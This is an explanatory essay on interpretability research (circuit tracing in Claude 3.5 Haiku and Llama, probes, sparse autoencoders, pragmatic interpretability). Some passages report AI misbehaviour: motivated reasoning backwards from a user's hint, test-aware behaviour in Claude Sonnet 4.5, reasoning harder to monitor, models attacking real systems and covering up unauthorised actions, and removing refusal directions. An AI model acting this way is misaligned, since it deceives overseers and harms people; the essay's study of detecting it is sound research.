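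The most specific test was to replace the Texas features with California features. Lindsey and colleagues first traced the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and got a similar graph, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas sentence and activated the California features from the Oakland graph, the model answered "Sacramento".

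The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so any shortcut from Dallas to Austin could still have operated, but the swap outweighed it, at least at the strength the researchers used. The swap also shows that the later steps can produce the capital of whichever state is swapped in, since the model is unlikely to have memorised a link from Dallas to Sacramento. Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The researchers suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

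This largely answers the questions that the Texas feature alone left open. The Dallas features produce the Texas representation, the "say Austin" features combine it with the request for a capital, and changing that representation changes the answer. The graph doesn't explain why the attention heads moved this information to the end of the sentence.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention makes it possible to trace what a head copies, but it hides why the head attended where it did. For some prompts, this is the main thing that needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" connect directly to the output "Sally". The graph therefore shows that the model outputs "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

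An attention head determines how much to attend to each position by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it could attend to. The score for a pair of positions is high when the query and key match. The head then converts its scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break the score down into pairs of features. If the stream at each position is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ, then the score is also a sum:

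score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here i indexes the features at the current position, j indexes those at the position the head might attend to, and W combines the head's query and key weights. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers list the largest terms first.

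Researchers also need to know which attention heads are responsible for each edge in the graph. This is very hard with transcoder features, because information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream at every layer between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, two features ten layers apart have more than 100 billion possible paths between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by going back to autoencoders, which they train on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, so they can calculate each head's contribution to it. However, they lose the main benefit of transcoders, because the edges again pass through the nonlinear neurons of an MLP layer.

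In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers found two stages. First, heads at the word "Sally" attend to a title before a name and copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. Later heads at the second "Aunt" then attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the input that determines where these later heads attend, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that other heads compensate, because they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many when they froze the rest.

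A second case concerns a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because there was a "B" in the prompt. The new method found heads that attend to features for "correct answer", and moving these features to a different option changed the model's choice. But error nodes kept the researchers from fully tracing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

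Kamath and colleagues also used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a mechanism they did not expect. When the model is asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model answers the banana question by first working out the right colour and then comparing it with the one in the question.

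This breakdown explains a head's scores, but the share of attention each position receives also depends on the scores at every other position. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the score of another word. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small groups of directions in the queries and keys that correspond to recognisable features, and measures how much of the score these features leave unexplained.

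### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

All of these methods are based on the assumption that researchers need to learn new features before they can trace a circuit. The evidence for this included a comparison by Marks and colleagues, who needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, far more than the number of autoencoder features required. Arora and colleagues challenged the assumption in 2026.

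According to Arora and colleagues, comparisons like this wrongly treated each number in an MLP layer's output as a neuron. The layer produces that output by multiplying its neurons' activations by a set of weights, so each number mixes the activations of many neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

They also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. Their method, RelP, freezes attention and normalisation at their values on the prompt, as Anthropic's does. In Llama models, the neurons' nonlinearity multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP freezes this factor too. When two activations are multiplied together, RelP gives each half the credit. It needs one backward pass through the model to calculate the slopes, compared with ten for the averaging method.

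Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M, using the same four kinds of agreement sentence. They chose the circuit's neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs by setting all the neurons outside it to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and setting those neurons to their averages instead removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits of the same size made from autoencoder features did no better. They also report supporting results from two Gemma models.

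A circuit with few neurons can still be complex, however. When Arora and colleagues also tested the connections, they needed about 100,000 of them, too many for anyone to read in a diagram, to get above 80% of the model's performance.

They also traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups that match those found in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

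The researchers knew which groups they were looking for and set aside more than 200 neurons, which makes the match with Claude less striking. Some labels are also imprecise, as one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. The interventions are better evidence, because across 50 questions of this kind, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases.

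Unlike learned features, neurons require no extra training. They are also the model's own parts, so the graph needs no error nodes for whatever a dictionary failed to capture. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLT features gave better results than neurons, but they selected neurons just by ignoring those below a certain strength. Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't test neurons with a good attribution method. Their own results compare neurons with autoencoder features, not with a CLT for the same model, so they don't show whether neurons or a CLT give the clearer graph. Still, the results make it hard to justify training a large dictionary without first trying neurons.

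### Tracing the circuit behind a probe

Most attribution graphs trace what led to the model's next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead traces what led to a linear probe's score. A model that reads a toxic message quoted in a harassment report may recognise that it is toxic and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed". A graph for that word might not include the features that detected the toxicity.

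A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so the method needs little change. The probe's direction replaces the direction that a later feature would read, and the edges measure how much each CLT feature contributes to the score. Palit and colleagues did this for probes that detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small open models.

For each prompt, they also traced the next token, and then compared the two graphs. They removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the next token's graph, or in both. In Gemma-2-2B, the results for two of the probes were:

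| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the score by more than half without changing the next token. This means much of what makes toxicity decodable there has no effect on which token comes next. Those features could still affect later words, which the researchers didn't test.

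Palit and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that "knowing and saying" depend on separate circuits. They chose the first group of features because those features were missing from the next token's graph, so it isn't surprising that removing them rarely changed the token. The features in both graphs mattered to both results, especially for truthfulness. In the other model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph barely changed the probe's score. A lower score also doesn't prove that the information is gone. *Refit the Probe* describes experiments in which deleting a probe's direction harmed a model's performance but did not erase the information the probe had detected.

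The graphs are more useful for finding out what a probe responds to. The toxicity probe seems to depend heavily on particular words, since much of its score came from two features in the first layer, one active on insults about people's intelligence and the other on slurs and strong swearing. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on positive and negative prompts, which suggests that it detects the kind of text rather than the opinion in it. One of the main features for truthfulness responds to the names of cities and countries, probably because the false statements in the dataset included ones like "The Capital of France is Berlin".

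## What circuits add, and what representations can do alone

Tracing a circuit takes much more work than training a probe. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues best illustrates what researchers gain from it, and covers many behaviours besides the Dallas question. Lindsey and colleagues selected cases in which their attribution graphs had worked, so the cases show what a circuit can reveal but not how often it does.

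### Methods the model does not describe

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The features active during the sum don't obviously contradict this. Some respond to numbers that end in 6 or 9 and others to sums that end in 5, and someone adding in columns would need both. But the attribution graph shows two parallel paths:

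- On the approximate path, features for the rough size of the numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates one for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, features for the final digits activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. That feature activates one for sums that end in 5.

Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. People carry the 1 because they work out the tens digit separately, but the approximate path estimates the whole sum, so there is nothing to carry.

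Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in the conversation where Claude described carrying the 1, and found the same features. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a different process, so its explanation need not match its method.

The "6 + 9" feature is also active on text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including astronomical tables, accounts and academic references. One reference is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The journal's publication year is its volume number plus 1959, so the model can predict the year by adding 36 and 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who saw only the passages that activate the feature might have thought it had several unrelated meanings.

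The graphs also show that one feature can have different effects in different problems. On the expression (4 + 5) × 3, features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output "9", as they would if that were the whole problem. But they also activate later features that represent 9 as an intermediate step, and the model outputs 27. A researcher who knew only that the 4 + 5 features were active couldn't tell which effect would determine the answer.

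In another case, the model's written reasoning was misleading in a way that matters more for safety. Lindsey and colleagues asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4. (The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way.)

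Features for 4, 5 and 0.8 would be active whether the model had calculated forwards from the cosine or backwards from the hint. The graph shows that it worked backwards, getting 0.8 from the user's hint of 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If this account is right, a hint of 3 should produce a cosine of about 0.6, which anyone with access to the model could check.

### Why a model makes things up

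Claude 3.5 Haiku answers that Michael Jordan played basketball, but when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders on other models to find features for names a model recognises and names it does not. They also showed that these features affect whether the model treats a question as answerable.

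Those findings fit two designs. The model might answer by default and decline when it detects an unfamiliar name, or it might decline by default and answer when it detects a familiar one. In the attribution graph, features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Features for known people and known answers inhibit that group. So Claude declines by default, and a familiar name lets it answer by suppressing the "can't answer" features.

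Lindsey and colleagues tested this in both directions. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline, and the interventions that worked needed strengths well above normal. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

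Even a partial account of a circuit helps explain one kind of error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, an author of the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name any. If a familiar name inhibits the "can't answer" features, a model could answer even when it fails to recall the fact.

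The researchers found that this is roughly what happened. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The circuit also suggests looking for more errors of this kind in obscure questions about famous people.

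In an earlier set of Anthropic's informal notes, from November 2025, Goel and colleagues traced a different error. When harmful content put pressure on a model as it answered multiple-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. Features related to harm and refusal turned its attention away from the correct option, and steering just one feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

The model could otherwise answer these questions, but it was choosing the wrong letter because of an error in where it attends. The low score alone could be mistaken for a sign of missing knowledge, and teaching the model more facts would not fix the error. A probe for harmful content would have been active on these questions too, but it would not have explained the wrong choices.

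### Choosing where to intervene

Language models produce one token at a time, so a model could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the last word and then choosing a word that rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this when it continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A list of active features wouldn't have shown that the model was planning, since a rabbit feature is unsurprising just after the word "carrot". But the graph connects the sound of "grab it" to features for rhymes, those features to the candidate words, and the candidates to the final word. The rabbit features also help produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up a comparison.

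This gave the researchers a specific prediction to test. They inhibited the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated one for "green" at each position in turn. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there also changed the middle of the line, so that it led up to "habit".

They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word. One poem that began "The silver moon casts its gentle light" continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model had rewritten the whole line to fit the new ending, though it no longer rhymed. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their dictionary had no features for some of the words.

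In their multilingual experiment, they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and picked out 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in the pruned attribution graphs for all three. A researcher who compared only the active features would therefore have overestimated how much of the computation the three prompts shared.

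The circuits did share an overall structure, in which one group of features represents the operation (finding an opposite), another the word to apply it to, and another the language. Lindsey and colleagues could change each of these without disturbing the others. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. They set the synonym features to six times their normal strength, though the answer began to change at about four times in all three languages.

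The connections also help answer the long-debated question of whether multilingual models work internally in English. Many middle-layer features are the same across languages, which suggests that the models don't. But these shared features connect more strongly to English output words, while output words in other languages depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's representations are multilingual and that English is the default output. Comparing the features alone would have supported only the claim that the representations are multilingual.

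In a medical example, researchers told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never named it.

A probe could probably have detected that the model was representing preeclampsia. The graph also shows that the pregnancy features contributed most to that diagnosis, followed by blood pressure, and that the model was representing a second possible diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model fell back on the second diagnosis and suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, a common symptom of those disorders.

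This was a textbook case, and the method worked less well on another. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question would help distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had chosen it for that reason.

### Deciding when to start a new line

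The circuits discussed so far consist of separate features with labels such as "Texas" or "say a capital". *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2025) describes a computation that is easier to understand as geometry.

Some text has a fixed line width, and a model that continues it has to predict when the next line starts. Suppose the earlier lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has reached 52. That leaves eight characters, so "cat" fits after a space, but "elephant" needs nine with the space and has to go on the next line. The model receives tokens instead of letters, so it must somehow work out how many characters each token contains, keep a running total, and compare it with the width of the earlier lines.

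Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the running total as a position along a curve in activation space, which the activations move along as the line gets longer. The curve bends through several dimensions, which keeps nearby totals close together while making distant ones easier to tell apart. Sparse features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, so one feature might be active early in a line and another near the end.

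A researcher with only those features would have a set of detectors for different parts of a line. The curve would give her a simpler description of the same information, but she still wouldn't know how the model decides that a line is full. That decision depends on how the total compares with the line width, so the same total of 52 calls for a different decision if the lines are 80 characters wide.

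Attention heads compare the current total with the width of the earlier lines, which the model represents along a similar curve. The heads' query and key weights rotate one curve relative to the other, so a head attends most strongly to the end of an earlier line when the current total is slightly below that line's width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output estimates the space left more precisely than any one head could alone.

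Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word. The model represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. To test this account, the researchers changed the part of the activations that represents the running total, and the model's predictions about line breaks changed.

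The researchers also used the circuit to create an illusion. Its attention heads have to find the ends of earlier lines, so other text that draws their attention should disrupt the count. The researchers inserted "@@", which appears in records of changes to computer code, into ordinary text, and it disrupted the count. Reading the running total perfectly with a probe would not have given them a reason to try "@@", because the error comes from what the attention heads respond to.

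### When detection or control is enough

Many safety tasks don't require finding circuits. A company that wants to block harmful requests needs a detector that works, and may not need to know how the model came to represent harm. Engineers who want to stop an unwanted behaviour may need only an intervention that reliably stops it.

For example, researchers have stopped several open models from refusing harmful requests by deleting a single direction from their activations. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced 200 varied harmful prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found several dozen features that consistently contributed to refusals. These features fell into several groups, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no direction. Someone who only wants to switch refusals off doesn't need to understand that mechanism.

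*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had no detailed account of how the model recognised a test or how recognising one changed its actions. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did not improve on it.

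This is strong evidence that an intervention can be useful without a circuit. Without the intervention, Anthropic might have mistaken a model that recognised its tests for one that behaved well. But the 8% figure is harder to interpret. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that a core difficulty in this kind of work is checking that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the model's awareness of the test. Tracing a path from that awareness to the model's choices would help, but so would comparing the result with the effect of subtracting other directions of the same size.

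### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it tested whether they were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team trained classifiers to do this, then tested them on different datasets, including jailbreaks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

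| Classifier | Similar data | New kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training data | Much worse than the probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between them and the linear probe. The team had expected a classifier made of a few features with clear meanings to handle new data better than the probe, because it would be less able to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

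One likely reason for the failure is that autoencoders can drop weak signals, while a linear probe can use everything in the activations. The probe also learns from labels, so it can find the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, even if no dictionary has a feature for it.

Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results when it used autoencoders for unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model. The team still considers them useful for discovering things researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as the features for known and unknown names. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends building a dataset and training a probe.

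These results compare two ways of reading a representation. The autoencoder classifiers used no information about how the model computes harmfulness or what later layers do with it, so their failure is evidence against autoencoders as detectors but provides little evidence about circuits.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team spent many months judging its autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but still couldn't tell whether improvements on these measures mattered. It learned more from tasks with a clear measure of success.

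The December 2025 post recommends organising research around "proxy tasks". A researcher starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as getting models to behave the same way in tests as in real use. Then she finds a task on current models that would show progress towards that goal, such as suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. She tries the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to more complex ones only if those fail.

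The post gives several reasons for abandoning the aim of fully reverse-engineering a network. Autoencoders leave substantial errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. And models now use tools and produce long chains of reasoning, so explaining a single token covers much less of what they do. Robert Wiblin wrote in the introduction to his interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

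The post still supports continuing ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several, but argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks. It also accepts understanding as a goal if researchers can test it. For example, they might predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from behaving deceptively, or try to uncover a goal that other researchers deliberately trained into a model. Predicting that "@@" would disrupt line breaks is a test of the same kind.

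At the time, more people still seemed to be working on reverse engineering. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that it had 100 to 200 full-time-equivalent researchers, compared with 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability.

Some critics think that demanding practical results would rule out important discoveries. One reader of the Google DeepMind post commented that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This is a fair objection to requiring a practical purpose for every project, but it doesn't help anyone choose between projects, since most research without a clear use does not lead to anything like Newton's mechanics. The post also allows projects that begin with curiosity, as long as researchers limit the time they spend and later test what they have found.

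Methods that examine a model's internals take a lot of resources, and the pragmatic approach compares them with methods that need fewer resources and no access to the internals. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this comparison will select research for its scores rather than for the understanding it produces. I think this is a real risk if the tasks measure only detection or control. The risk is smaller if they include explaining an unexpected error or predicting a new one, where knowing the circuit should help.

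The case for giving up on full reverse engineering also depends on how tangled neural networks are. Google DeepMind lists superposition among the main obstacles to reverse engineering. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition.

Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing information about cars there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. If he is right, they saw where the information went and wrongly assumed that something used it, and the best-known early example of superposition depended on that mistake.

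He also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the audit, about 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The percentages depend on how the auditors treat weak activations and what they count as a single job. Even if the percentages are accurate, researchers would still have to find out how the neurons work together, though knowing what each neuron responds to would remove one reason for thinking that task hopeless.

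### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs and traced the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced a similar change a year after Google DeepMind did. Lindsey (3 December 2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how those parts interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

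Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new needs than with the failure of old methods. One is that written reasoning is becoming less reliable for monitoring models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, developers will need ways to check the models' activations directly.

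Another reason is that Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Developers need to find out why and explain the causes to the public. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

The team now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that doesn't show in their written output, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models reason and generalise, at more than one level of detail. So the team has moved away from describing a whole model as a network of parts, but it still does more than build detectors.

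These two priorities require different methods. A monitor that flags possible concealment by a model could rely on a probe. An investigation into why a model attacked a real system has to distinguish causes from features that were merely present. Suppose researchers find that a feature for taking part in a test was active during the attack. The model might have attacked because it thought the target was part of an exercise, or it might have represented the possibility of a test without this affecting its decision. Investigators would need at least an intervention to tell which was true, and a circuit to learn how the belief led to the action.

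But they may not need a complete circuit. If removing the feature stopped the attack in repeated runs and removing comparable features didn't, that might be enough to decide what to change in training. In an investigation like this, tracing would be most useful for suggesting which features to test.

### Whether a detector works on new inputs

The main reply to the pragmatic approach is that a detector may fail in unfamiliar situations if nobody knows what it responds to. A probe can learn any pattern that separates the labels in its training data, including one that disappears when the model, the topic or the behaviour changes. If researchers know how a model produces a behaviour, they may be able to predict when a detector will miss it.

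Palit and colleagues, for example, traced a truthfulness probe and found that it relies partly on the names of cities and countries. This gives a clear reason to expect the probe to be less reliable on statements that don't mention places. But the researchers could also have discovered this without a circuit, by testing the probe on other subjects.

Google DeepMind's post recommends more testing of this kind. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. Such a detector would score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team suggests continuing to look for ways the test could differ from the real goal, and trying the detector on different data.

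Researchers can test a detector without knowing the circuit behind it if they can collect suitable data. They can gather many true and false statements, but they may have few or no confirmed examples of a future model deceiving its developers, and a model that recognises tests may not behave naturally in them. They can train a model to have a hidden goal and use it as a test case, but then they have to assume that goals which arise by accident will look similar inside the model. When they have fewer real cases to test a detector on, they have to rely more on knowing why it works.

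The features for known answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku show how this might matter. Suppose a developer used them to detect made-up facts, assuming that the model knows an answer when they are active. This would work on the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin. But the features were also active on the Karpathy question, where the model recognised the name and gave a false answer, so the detector could fail on the kind of question it was meant to catch.

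The developer would learn about this in advance from the circuit, in which recognising a name can suppress the "can't answer" features even if the model doesn't know the particular fact. Still, the features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a well-chosen threshold might have separated the two. Lindsey and colleagues didn't build such a detector, and a probe trained on enough questions about famous people might do better without anyone tracing a circuit.

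On harmful prompts, by contrast, the linear probe was harder to interpret than the other kind of classifier but worked better on new data. So readable features don't necessarily make a classifier more reliable, although this result doesn't show whether knowing the circuit behind a classifier would help. For interventions, the evidence slightly favours circuits, because Claude Opus 4.7 made better predictions when given information about features' connections in the small May 2026 experiment by Goel and colleagues.

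A fairer test would start with several probes that score equally well on familiar data. One group of researchers would trace what each probe responds to and predict where it would fail. A second group would have the same amount of time to make predictions from the training data and ordinary error analysis. Both groups would then compare their predictions with the probes' performance on data that neither had examined. If the first group's predictions were no more accurate, it would be hard to justify tracing circuits just to make detectors more reliable.

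## Whether a traced circuit is the model's own mechanism

A traced circuit can help researchers predict a model's errors only if the model actually uses it. There are two main reasons to doubt that it does. A circuit made of transcoder features describes a replacement network, which may compute the right output differently from the original. And when researchers search the original network directly, they often find many circuits that pass the same tests.

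### When a transcoder learns a different computation

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains that a transcoder can imitate a model's results using a different computation. Two sorting programs, for example, can put a list in the same order by different steps. Sparse autoencoders don't carry this risk because they only describe activations. If an autoencoder's features are badly chosen, the model's computation will be hard to follow, but the features still describe what the activations contain.

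Olah demonstrates the problem with a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. As in the pizza method, two neurons are enough for each number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists that were mostly zeros, it learned almost exactly these features.

He then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. At 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature for that list:

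feature's contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. The product p · x is the sum of the first three numbers, so the feature turns on when they add up to more than 2. For p, they add up to 3, so the feature has strength 1 and writes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which is the correct output. But the original layer has no neuron that combines the three numbers, so the transcoder has memorised a list that the layer processes in the same way as any other.

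The sparsity penalty favours memorising p, because the ordinary features need three active units to handle it and the memorised feature needs only one. Both give the right output, so the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between them. The ordinary features for those three numbers also shifted so that they stayed off on p. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the repetition and the sparsity penalty, so it needs some of each.

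The two computations give the same output on p. But if the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer returns (1.1, 1, 1), while the memorised feature returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A researcher who traced the first output through the transcoder would conclude that it depends on all three inputs, when it depends only on the first.

Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the original layer has a 1 where an output meets its own input and a 0 where it meets either of the other two. The memorised feature has a 1 in all nine places. Comparing the full tables would cost far too much in a real model, so Olah compares their effects on random small changes v and adds the difference to the training loss:

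added penalty = average over random v of ‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖²

In the toy model this removed the memorised feature, though it left some of the ordinary ones slightly distorted.

Jacobian matching may not work as well in a language model. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which would match the Jacobian without doing the computation. An exact match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will include small effects from those other features, and a good transcoder should ignore them. Olah calls the note very preliminary.

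An ordinary transcoder can also differ only so much from the model's own mechanism, because it has to reproduce the layer's true output using a single nonlinear step. A sorting program would be similarly constrained if it had to match another program's memory after every operation. Cross-layer transcoders can probably differ more, because a feature can write directly to a much later layer and skip steps that the original model takes.

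### Tracing a mechanism researchers already knew

If researchers already know how a model performs a task, they can check whether circuit tracing finds the same mechanism. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out part of the mechanism GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

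Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on this model and building an attribution graph for that sentence. The researchers picked out the features with the most influence on the answer. Then they ran the sentence with about 100 different starting years to see which ending years each feature promoted. These are five of the features they describe:

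| Starting years that activate it | Ending years it promotes |
|---|---|
| Almost any | After 12, and especially after 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years |
| Odd years | Even years |

Researchers used the graph to find relevant features without the laborious interventions of the original study. The text that activates the most influential feature also suggests that it is part of a comparison, since the feature tends to be active just before the later years in a passage full of dates. One such date was in Roman numerals.

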